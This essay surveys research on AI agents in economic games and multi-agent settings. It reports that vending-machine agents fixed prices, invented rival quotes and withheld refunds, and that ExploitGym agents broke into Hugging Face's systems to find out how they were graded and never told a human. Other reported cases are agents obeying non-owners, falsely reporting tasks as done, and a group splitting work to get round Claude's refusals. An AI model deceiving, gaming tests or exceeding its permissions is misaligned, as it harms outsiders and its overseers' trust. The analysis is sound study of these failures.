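A model acting for a person or a business owes loyalty to that principal and fair dealing to everyone else, and these duties can conflict. Suppose a café owner who would pay up to 12 dollars a kilo for coffee beans asks an agent to buy them as cheaply as possible. Opening at 9 dollars is ordinary bargaining. Inventing a rival quote of 8 dollars is a lie at the supplier's expense, and offering 12 dollars straight away out of kindness would be unfair to the owner.

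Game results are harder to interpret when a model acts for someone else. A model that gives half of 100 dollars to a stranger looks generous if the money is its own and careless if it belongs to a client. A model that defects may be selfish, or it may be following instructions. Assigned personas changed behaviour in one-shot games more than the choice of chatbot did, and a principal's instructions may have a similar effect.

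*Missing Social Instincts*, an undated, informal and unfinished demo, tested early chatbots such as GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and GPT-4. The models usually cooperated. When told to play for a human who had to survive, they became harsher, for example by putting out another player's fire to save wood, but it took hours of trying different prompts to produce this behaviour. Reminding the models that unethical acts damage a reputation generally made them more cooperative.

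### What people consider appropriate

Knowing what people expect of a model helps us judge whether it acts properly for its principal. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments on these expectations, with samples chosen to represent the British and American populations.

In the first, 1,153 British participants rated every way of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person was making the decision, and half read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants chose one of four ratings, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer in their group. This method measures what people believe others approve of, which is closer to a social norm than private opinion is.

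Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both people and models. But they rated eight of the eleven splits less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that left the recipient with £7 or less. The largest gap, for giving £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, about a third of the 0.67 between neighbouring points on the scale. The gaps were generally larger for selfish splits than for generous ones.

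The rating for the equal split fell by almost as much, 0.20. An equal split is not stingy, so some participants may object to people handing the decision to a machine at all. The ratings also show a wish for more generosity, because nearly twice as many participants gave the top rating to giving away the full £10 when a model did it as when a person did.

The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which the responder can reject the offer. 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer. One group read about two people, another about a model making the offer to a person, and a third about a model responding to a person's offer.

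| Who makes the offer → who responds | How appropriate rejecting seemed, compared with two people |
|---|---|
| Person → model | No significant difference for any offer |
| Model → person, offers of half or less | No significant difference |
| Model → person, offers above half | More appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17 |

The first row suggests that people accept a model that enforces fairness on somebody's behalf, even though each refusal also costs that person money. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the opposite, because people tend to see machines as tools that should not punish anyone. For an offer of nothing, the rating was 0.11 lower when a model rejected it, and the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.20. This makes a strong objection unlikely but doesn't prove that people see no difference.

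The last row is odd because rejecting an offer of 8 out of 10 leaves the responder without the 8 and the generous model's principal without the remaining 2. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a model treat its own principal unfairly, although the rejection would leave that principal even worse off. The ratings also cannot rule out that participants took such an offer for a malfunction.

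The two experiments suggest that people want a model to be fair when it alone decides, without giving away too much of its principal's money. By that standard, the many models that offered about half in SILICA's ultimatum game behaved acceptably, while Qwen2.5-7B, which offered 60%, was too generous.

However, ratings may not predict behaviour, and studies of behaviour disagree. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than to low offers from computers. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected low offers from an artificial agent more often than the same offers from a human, and rejected high ones less often. The results may differ because the older study used a simple computer, to which people would hardly attribute any intent. Participants in both of the 2026 paper's experiments also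 came from rich Western countries, and attitudes to artificial intelligence differ between countries.

### A year of running vending machines

In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with 500 dollars and runs a single vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. Its goal is to earn as much as possible, and it is scored only on its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of whether an agent can stay coherent and run a business profitably over a long period, so Andon Labs did not design it mainly to test ethics. Some of the simulated suppliers are themselves adversarial.

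In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can send each other messages, goods and money. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed there in six runs. They knew their competitors were AI agents but not which models, because each agent used a human name. They could complain to simulated management, which accepted complaints but never intervened, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine.

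GPT-5.6 Sol arranged the first price agreement, proposing that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, while Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement first, it then complained to the management and demanded that they intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it.

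Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs. It tried to set minimum prices and divide the products among the sellers, while planning to undercut the others on the most profitable items. It also became a wholesaler. It offered its competitors discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted and threatened a price war if they refused.

| Model | Agreements broken in six runs | Final balance, roughly |
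|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | $3,200 |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Inc. Russia both report the counts of broken agreements, and TechFeed reports the balances. The counts are totals rather than rates, so a model that made more agreements also had more chances to break one. The model that broke the most agreements did not earn the most. Opus 5 set a record of 11,182 dollars, but that was in the solo version, where it had no competitors to collude with.

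Breaking a price agreement is also an ambiguous offence. For the sellers, the agreement is a social dilemma in which undercutting is defection. But the agreement harms their customers, and a seller who breaks it lowers the price. If Opus 5 had kept all its promises, it would have been a more reliable partner but worse for everyone buying water. We should therefore count the false promise against it, but not the lower price.

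Its treatment of customers and suppliers is less ambiguous. It invented cheaper quotes from other suppliers to get lower prices. In the solo version, it never lied directly to customers but deliberately ignored their requests for refunds it owed. TechRepublic reports that it paid customers a total of $8.54 in the six Arena runs.

### What an instruction to make money reveals

One defence of Opus 5 is that it did its job. Andon Labs asked the models to make money and scored nothing else, so a model that turned down a profitable lie would have scored lower. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena prompt for that model included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. If the July prompt contained the same threat, the models were also playing to survive, much like the chatbots in the firewood demo.

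Employers rarely list everything they don't want. An owner who tells a new manager to make as much money as possible still expects the manager to obey the law, and most managers would understand that. A bare instruction to make a profit therefore tests which unstated limits a model assumes. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later moved towards similar agreements, so ignorance of the law can't explain its conduct.

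Loyalty doesn't fully explain this behavior either. In a real business, price-fixing would expose the owner to prosecution, and unpaid refunds would bring complaints or lawsuits. Opus 5 also planned to install a second machine although its instructions allowed only one. An agent that takes such risks without asking is pursuing the number it was told to raise, which is only part of what its principal wants.

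Comparing models that had the same basic goal tells us more about disposition than any single run. Andon Labs published results for several models during 2026:

| Month | Model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less than earlier Claude models | None found |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Yes, the only one of three competitors to start it | Lied to a supplier about a rival's quote |
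| July | Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined it in all six runs | Invented rival quotes |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | All three deceived suppliers |

A model can try to make money without lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by Opus 4.8. The model also performed worse than its predecessors, which may be because honesty cost it money or because it was a weaker trader. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the earlier tactics. For example, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

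The newest tests found cheating without collusion. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no price-fixing in six solo runs of each model and four Arena games between them. But Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $14,428 in its solo runs, well above Opus 5's record, so a model can earn more without a cartel. A developer that trained its model only to avoid price-fixing would have missed all three kinds of cheating.

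These comparisons are suggestive at best, because each Arena result depends on the other players and a handful of games cannot establish how often a model behaves in a certain way. Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs itself regards the July results as individual observations rather than a sound basis for ranking models by reliability. The results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's own tests. Days before the July report, the company announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true if Anthropic's tests contain fewer situations in which lying is advantageous.

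The models also knew that they were in a simulation, and there was no human comparison group. People can bluff in poker and still be honest at work, and some would surely fix prices in a business game for points. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably do. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but we still don't know how the models would act with real suppliers.

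A useful next experiment would add one sentence telling the model to obey the law and deal honestly, and change nothing else. If the model stopped lying, the main problem would be that it does not assume these limits unless told, which a principal can fix by stating them. If it kept lying, the profit goal would be overriding explicit instructions, which is a much more serious problem.

### How people treat artificial partners

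People on the other side of a deal often treat machines less well than they treat other people. Researchers call the drop in cooperation the *machine penalty*. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found evidence against distrust as the explanation. In their experiments, people played social dilemmas and similar games with either a human or an artificial agent. Participants expected the artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, yet they cooperated with them less and exploited them more.

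A model that is always kind may serve the person or business it acts for badly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, tested this with 1,152 participants and language models of that time. Each participant exchanged non-binding messages with a partner before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The partner was either another person or a model with one of three personas. The "cooperative" model was told to help the other player, and the "selfish" model was told to maximise its own payoff. The "fair" model was told to care about both players but give its own interests somewhat more weight.

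When participants knew they were dealing with a machine, they cooperated about as much with the fair model as people did with each other. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative model, even though it almost always cooperated, and even less with the selfish one.

| Persona of the model | What the model did | Human cooperation, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Usually cooperated, sometimes broke its promise | No significant difference |
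| Cooperative | Almost always cooperated | Lower, by about half a standard deviation |
| Selfish | Often promised to cooperate, then defected | Lower, by about one standard deviation |

All three models, including the selfish one, announced an intention to cooperate in more than 99% of their messages or conversations, so friendly talk does not explain the difference. Participants differed more in what they expected other people to do. Those who met the fair model expected the most cooperation from other participants. Those who met the cooperative model were divided between cooperating in return and taking advantage of it, and they rated it less intelligent than a human partner.

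Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated more with models that occasionally broke their promises than with models that never did, though frequent betrayal reduced cooperation. The fair model, which occasionally broke promises, differed from the cooperative one in its whole persona, including how it wrote. The broken promises may therefore have had nothing to do with its success, and the result doesn't show that agents should sometimes lie. When the fair model defected, its written reasoning was mostly about the risk of being exploited or ending up with less than the other player. An agent could guard against both openly by making its cooperation conditional and saying so in advance.

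The fair persona also comes close to what a principal would want from an agent. It puts one side first without ignoring the other, roughly as we expect a good estate agent or lawyer to do. But the experiment used a single anonymous encounter, and the models had no real client whose money they could lose.

People may also use cooperative agents as an excuse to stop cooperating themselves. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, explored this possibility in a computer simulation. The players were simple strategies, and the more successful ones spread through the population. They compared agents that always cooperated, agents whose willingness to cooperate was set by the players, and agents that copied the players. Only the copying agents made it easier for cooperation to take hold among the players. With the other two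 kinds, players could leave the cooperating to the agents and keep free-riding.

In the Zurich public goods game, a selfish player's best choice depends on whether the other three group members are agents that always contribute or agents that copy the player. A player who contributes a point gives up 1 and gets back 0.4. If the agents always contribute, the player receives more from the pool but still loses 0.6 on each point contributed, so free-riding remains the selfish choice. If the agents copy the player, each point the player contributes leads to four points in the pool and returns 1.6, so even a selfish player gains by contributing.

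The simulation included neither people nor language models, so it can't show how real users would respond. Also, an agent that mirrors a free-riding principal will free-ride too.

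## Whose norms do agents follow when they work in groups?

An agent that mirrors its principal takes its standards from one person. When it works with many other agents, it may also pick up standards from them, and these can conflict with what its principal or an outsider would accept. Cooperation within a group therefore differs from respect for people outside it, and most economic games measure only cooperation.

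Suppose the Zurich public goods game included a fifth person who has no say in the game and loses 1 point for every point in the pool. If all four players contribute their 20 points, they still gain 48 points between them, but the outsider loses 80, so the five people together are 32 points worse off. A researcher who recorded only contributions would still count the four players as perfect cooperators. Price agreements between vending-machine agents have the same structure, with the customers as outsiders.

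### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent research organisation. Three researchers working for METR spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned.

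About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the agents active on the board at the time joined in, so the other 500 did not all refuse. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% participated, though some may have done so only briefly.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given such tasks looked for another way to get a passing grade, and turned to Hugging Face's systems for information about how the grading worked. This ignored OpenAI's written instructions, which clearly allowed only one specified weakness in one assigned target. In the vending-machine tests, the limits that models ignored were mostly unstated.

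METR used a language model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
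| Resetting the software in their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents expected the attack to help with their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

The attack is strong evidence that agents can cooperate in this way, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents operated under reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI also argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

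METR's account may describe the agents' reasoning too charitably, or make the group look better organised than it was. The records were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reviewing.

### The rules agents made for one another

The agents developed customs within days. They announced who was responsible for a shared resource, asked others to hold off on changing it and gave them a chance to veto risky plans. In one case, a team had agreed that only one agent could write to a shared location. A file there disappeared, and the agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It considered how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and restored the file only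 when nobody objected. The absent agent thanked it after returning.

Other agents followed the customs only in form. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, then took their silence as consent. Another expressed alarm after somebody overwrote work it had asked to be left alone.

One custom spread much as conventions do among people. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox so that replies would not get lost on the crowded board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked others to leave messages in its mailbox. Other agents then adopted the practice, including one that inspected another agent's mailbox and decided to copy it. METR counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

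These agents seem much better at learning local rules than the models in NormGym, but their task was easier because they often wrote their rules down for one another. GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better in NormGym when the prompt stated the norm.

The agents also showed some concern for fairness to one another. One reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair, since many others had their own tasks and deadlines. Most shared what they found even when this had no clear benefit for their own task, and METR did not notice agents free-riding on others' work. Unlike a player who contributes to a public goods game, however, an agent that shares a discovery gives up little, because it can still use the discovery.

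The common goal probably mattered as well. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working on the same software had conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. They tried to shut one another down and sometimes resorted to sabotage. Agents are evidently not always loyal to other agents.

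### Objections, refusals and reports

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that concluded another agent was probably engaged in malicious activity and refused outright to get involved. A second agent found that it could restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using. It held back because of the ethical risk but kept using access it had no right to.

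Another agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. One agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into helping an attacker), and the first agent obeyed. METR thinks the vetoing agent had probably joined the attack itself, so it may have been willing to break into a company's systems but not to mislead a person there.

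None of the agents reported the others to a human. METR searched all its records for agents that had considered doing so and found between three and six. One decided that reporting exposed login details was not its task. Others thought they had no way to reach a person, but they did not look for one. Some instead raised the problem on the message board with the group responsible for it.

It is unclear how typical these agents were. Before METR published its findings, Anderson pointed out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually receptive to an argument for continuing. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small, self-selected part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and the rest never had to decide whether to join.

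In a similar case, Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful software during a cybersecurity test. Instances of the model had also coordinated with agents in other test runs. He considers this less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it suggests that the behaviour is not specific to OpenAI's training.

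### Agents that gave up their own chances

In November 2026, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* reported that some agents had sacrificed their own chances to help the group. These cases come from METR's August investigation, and they look less selfless in METR's account.

In what METR calls "self-risking experiments", agents tried things that could end their runs or spoil their results, so that the others could learn more about the grading. This is a social dilemma, because everyone benefits from the information but only the volunteer bears the risk. The agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their allotted budget left and persuaded them to take part.

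Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the answer to their task by a forbidden route and believed the grading system would disqualify them for it. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

That belief was wrong. METR understands that OpenAI had not included the check the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the answer. They risked more than they believed, but generosity depends on what the giver expects to lose. Someone who gives away a banknote they think is forged shows little generosity, even if it is real.

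Social pressure also influenced agents' decisions. Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it was already disqualified, that the result could save hundreds of others and that it should honour its commitment. The agent was reluctant to waste its remaining budget but decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to go ahead. METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

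In an earlier case, an agent with little budget left agreed to a dangerous test that another agent urged it to take, and promised to report back. Its record ends immediately afterwards. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Some agents put themselves first. One agent proposed a kind of experiment and inspired several others to try it, but withdrew minutes before submitting its own because it judged the risk to its task too high for such a small benefit. A selfish player would also prefer to let others take the risk, though the agent had a reasonable argument that the group already knew enough.

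Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offered i24NEWS three hypotheses. Models may give in to repeated requests because developers train them to be agreeable. They may reproduce stories of solidarity from their training text, or training may have rewarded them for a group's success. The pressure from recruiters is consistent with both agreeableness and training for teamwork. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents.

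### Criticism in a public agent forum

The agents in ExploitGym shared a project and often answered one another. Agents in a public forum may have to handle criticism without a shared project. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when somebody challenges an agent on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. It compares five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar topics, such as philosophy and building computers. The Moltbook data cover three weeks in early 2026, just after the site opened. The Reddit comments come from 2018 to 2021, before text from language models became common there.

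A *challenge* was a reply that disputed an earlier comment or asked for evidence. A program detected challenges from phrases such as "source?" or "that's wrong". A *repair* was an attempt to resolve the issue by clarifying, correcting, apologising or supplying evidence. The study therefore measured how agents respond to criticism of their statements, which is a narrower question than whether they change their conduct.

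| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that received any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the original author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges followed by a substantive repair, judged by GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| The same, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Author returned, discussion continued and the author made a repair | 34.4% | 0.4% |

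The two language-model judges disagreed about how common repair was on Reddit, but both found it at least 14 times as often on Reddit as on Moltbook. Their figures come from a separate Reddit sample and include some cases in which the challenged author never returned. The last row excludes those cases, and its Moltbook figure represents only 4 of 1,005 challenges.

The program was much worse at recognising challenges on Moltbook, where only about 22% of the comments it flagged were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. After a correction for this, challenges on Reddit were about 11 times as likely to receive a reply as those on Moltbook, instead of 33 times. The gap remained large when Zhang and colleagues used only the first six months of each Reddit community, so Moltbook's newness doesn't explain it.

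Much of the gap seems to come from how the forum works. Most Moltbook comments respond directly to the original post, and agents rarely return after a reply, whether or not it is a challenge. Even on Reddit, authors returned only about 6 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an ordinary reply in a similar position.

Zhang and colleagues then presented four models with challenges outside the forum and varied what each model could see. When GPT-5.4 saw the challenge, its answer contained signs of repair in 40.9% of cases. The rate was 7.8% when it saw only a notification without the text, and 7.3% when it saw an uncritical comment of the same length on the same topic. The disagreement itself therefore prompted the repair.

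These agents could respond to criticism when they saw it, but they had little reason or opportunity to do so on the forum. METR's findings are consistent with this. Agents in ExploitGym read their board often, and several that had set off false alarms apologised and explained the mistake. But those agents also ran on different models and needed one another's help, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

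The result is a problem, whatever its cause, for a community that relies on its members to correct one another. If nobody returns to a disputed claim, the claim stays in place and newcomers never see anyone hold its author to account. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether harmful claims last longer on Moltbook.

### Misjudging whom to obey

An agent can also respond readily to others and still misjudge its obligations. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) describe what they call failures of social coherence. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers. Each agent had an owner, but over two weeks twenty researchers also talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

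The agents repeatedly misrepresented what people wanted, who had authority over them, who owned what and how strong a response a situation called for. They sometimes followed instructions from people who were not their owners. In one conflict over confidentiality, an agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program, without reliably checking that the sensitive information was gone. Other agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not.

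Selfishness doesn't explain these failures, and more willingness to help could have made some of them worse, because a stranger can easily turn an agent that does what everyone asks against its owner. Deferring to peers was similarly risky in the attack on Hugging Face, where some agents treated the message board as an authority that could approve or forbid their actions.

Because the researchers were trying to break the agents, the cases show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Faults in the software connecting the models to their tools also caused some of the problems.

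### Whether games predict conduct in deployment

Kumar and colleagues linked how models played games to the quality of the reports they wrote in teams. They did not link it to how the models treated outsiders, and the teams worked in an environment the researchers had built. The investigations of ExploitGym, Moltbook and *Agents of Chaos* did not compare agents' conduct with their game scores, so they cannot show that a game score predicts conduct in deployment.

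In the games, when groups of agents discussed fair ways to share income, individual agents moved further towards the group's view than students did. Agents seemed to show the same tendency when they quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. But they may equally have joined quickly because nearly all of them were seeking the same information, which would have given even very independent agents a reason to join.

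In *Outraged AI*, models that watched one stranger treat another unfairly punished the offender more often than people did. But during the attack, hardly any agent considered alerting a human to the harm done to Hugging Face. The two cases differed in both the models and the choice they faced. Observers in the game were asked in every round whether to punish, while an agent in ExploitGym had to think of reporting the others without being asked, find a way to do it and give up their help.

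In the vending-machine competition, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its rivals as soon as they had accepted a price agreement. METR found that in July it cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. It had competitors in the vending game and allies in ExploitGym, so a single cooperativeness score would have described its behaviour poorly in at least one of them.

Tests of single agents can also miss harm that a group would cause but none of its members would cause alone. Anderson describes a hacking group that got around Claude's refusals by dividing an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Yet the only group tests he found in system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a new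 model, were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5.

Researchers could check this directly by scoring several models in games, including games in which an outsider bears the loss, and then testing whether the scores predict which models respect outsiders' rules in real work. They can't test the internal model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, but GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available.

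## Where do the gaps come from, and can training or institutions close them?

Many models give generously but respond poorly to what others do. The right remedy depends on whether a model lacks a motive, has learned an unhelpful habit or has nothing to lose. Human-like averages cannot show which explanation is correct, because a machine can behave as people do without thinking as they do, as Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. However, the explanations do make different predictions.

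| Proposed cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Models imitate human text without the drives behind it | Human-like conduct in familiar situations, worse conduct in unfamiliar ones |
| Training as an assistant rewards agreeable behaviour | Less generous opening moves in models without that training |
| Models recall a type of game instead of tracking the players | Little change from round to round, or when the payoffs change |
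| Models have no lasting stake or reputation | More cooperation when a record follows an agent between encounters |

### Innate drives or learned conduct

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical future brain-like AI, thinks human social behaviour rests partly on innate drives. In his essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025), he defines social instincts as innate reactions in the hypothalamus and brainstem that contribute to social behaviour and moral intuitions.

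*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that today's language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. It warns instead about systems that search for whatever actions best achieve a goal. *Reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a system by trial, error and numerical rewards, tends to produce such systems. In one of the paper's examples, the lesson that lying is bad turns into the lesson that getting caught is bad.

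If Byrnes is right, models should lose some of their restraint as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation. The evidence so far is mixed. Several reasoning models, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning, cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested were no more selfish overall than older models. Neither result is a strong test, because Byrnes thinks imitation still supplies most of what current models can do.

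Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explain much of human conduct without starting from social instincts. They treat people as if they had a language model in their brains, which fills in a likely next step from what has happened so far, much as a model picks a likely next word. On this account, someone who enters a library lowers their voice because that is what people do in libraries. A norm is whatever behaviour a community encourages through its conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. It can be arbitrary, change over time and differ between an office and a group of friends.

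This theory gives more reason to expect that a language model can behave appropriately if it has enough context. Leibo and colleagues discuss a 2016 problem in which a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep phones. Researchers expected such common sense to be very hard to specify. A language model can already tell these items apart, and its user can tell it to act as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues say that when the model fails, it looks more like an actor forgetting which part to play.

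The NormGym results count against the optimistic reading. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse when it could only observe a community's behaviour and sanctions than when the prompt stated the norm. The vending-machine results are easier to reconcile with that reading. Claude Opus 5 could identify price-fixing as potentially illegal and did it anyway, but perhaps it was playing the ruthless trader that its instructions seemed to call for.

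The two views conflict less than they seem to. Leibo and colleagues offer their account as a useful model, not as a description of how people "really are", and Byrnes agrees that imitation alone can produce decent conduct. The main question is whether a system will keep behaving decently when it has a strong reason not to.

Psychologists also disagree about how much of this is innate in people. Heyes writes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that, under the prevailing theory, humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules. She considers a cultural-evolutionary alternative better supported, one that defines norms by what people do, including how they comply with norms and enforce them.

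Enforcement is harder to explain. Someone who enjoys approval has a reason to follow norms, and to punish cheats if onlookers take this as a sign of good character. But onlookers see it that way only where punishing cheats is already familiar, so something else, such as anger at being harmed, must have started the practice. A model could learn from text that people punish cheats, yet have neither the anger nor the wish for approval. It might then punish when a game offers that option, but fail to report a wrongdoer unless asked.

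### What assistant training adds

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a *base model*. They then usually train it further to answer requests helpfully, which is called *instruction tuning*. If instruction tuning makes models agreeable, a base model should contribute less than its tuned version in the first round of a public goods game.

Teo found this difference in the Qwen 2.5 family. Of the five settings he varied, instruction tuning had by far the largest effect on first-round contributions. He reports the gap as a regression coefficient of 0.120. If that is a share of the 20-token endowment, base models contributed 2.4 fewer tokens than instruction-tuned ones in the first round. The gap could be twice as large, because the notes to his results suggest that he rescaled the variable so that the two versions are two units apart. The gap was about a third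 smaller in rounds 6 to 10.

Teo suggests that instruction tuning brings out a prior tendency to cooperate. His comparison covers one model family, and instruction tuning teaches many things at once, so the comparison can't show that rewards for agreeable answers caused the gap. Tuning also seems to do more than raise contributions overall, since the largest tuned model contributed more when the game might continue than when it had a fixed end, while base models of every size contributed about the same in both cases.

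Assistant training also does not guarantee that a model will start by cooperating. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected from the first round, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast rarely both cooperated. Both models are assistants, so other parts of their training must matter too.

### Recalled games and missing stakes

The idea that models recall a type of game comes mainly from Teo, whose models held their contributions steady or raised them over ten rounds. Some of SILICA's results support it, since several models did not respond to a change in payoffs. But describing the game as competitive made Teo's smaller models contribute more and his larger ones less, so the larger models at least interpreted the description more accurately. Recall also explains frontier models' behavior less well. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, usually cooperated after its partner had cooperated and rarely after a defection,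 so it was clearly responding to the other player.

A lack of reputation cannot explain the gap on its own, because people in the Zurich experiment punished free-riders even though nobody could build a reputation there either. A better version of this explanation is that people bring habits from daily life, where they can lose a friend or a job by breaking a promise. Models are trained on text about these consequences but have never experienced them.

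That version predicts more cooperation from agents whose record follows them. The only support so far is indirect. Reminders about reputation generally made the chatbots in the firewood demo more cooperative, and simulated agents punished less when nobody would find out. Both results show that models react to the idea of reputation, but the agents had nothing to lose after the experiment ended.

Several of these causes may operate together. For instance, instruction tuning could make a model open generously, and recall could keep it playing the same way while its partner defects.

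### Rewarding moral conduct

If training causes the gaps, different training might help. Developers usually teach a model values indirectly, by having people compare its answers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead wrote the values into a formula. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model chooses a move, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring moves more likely.

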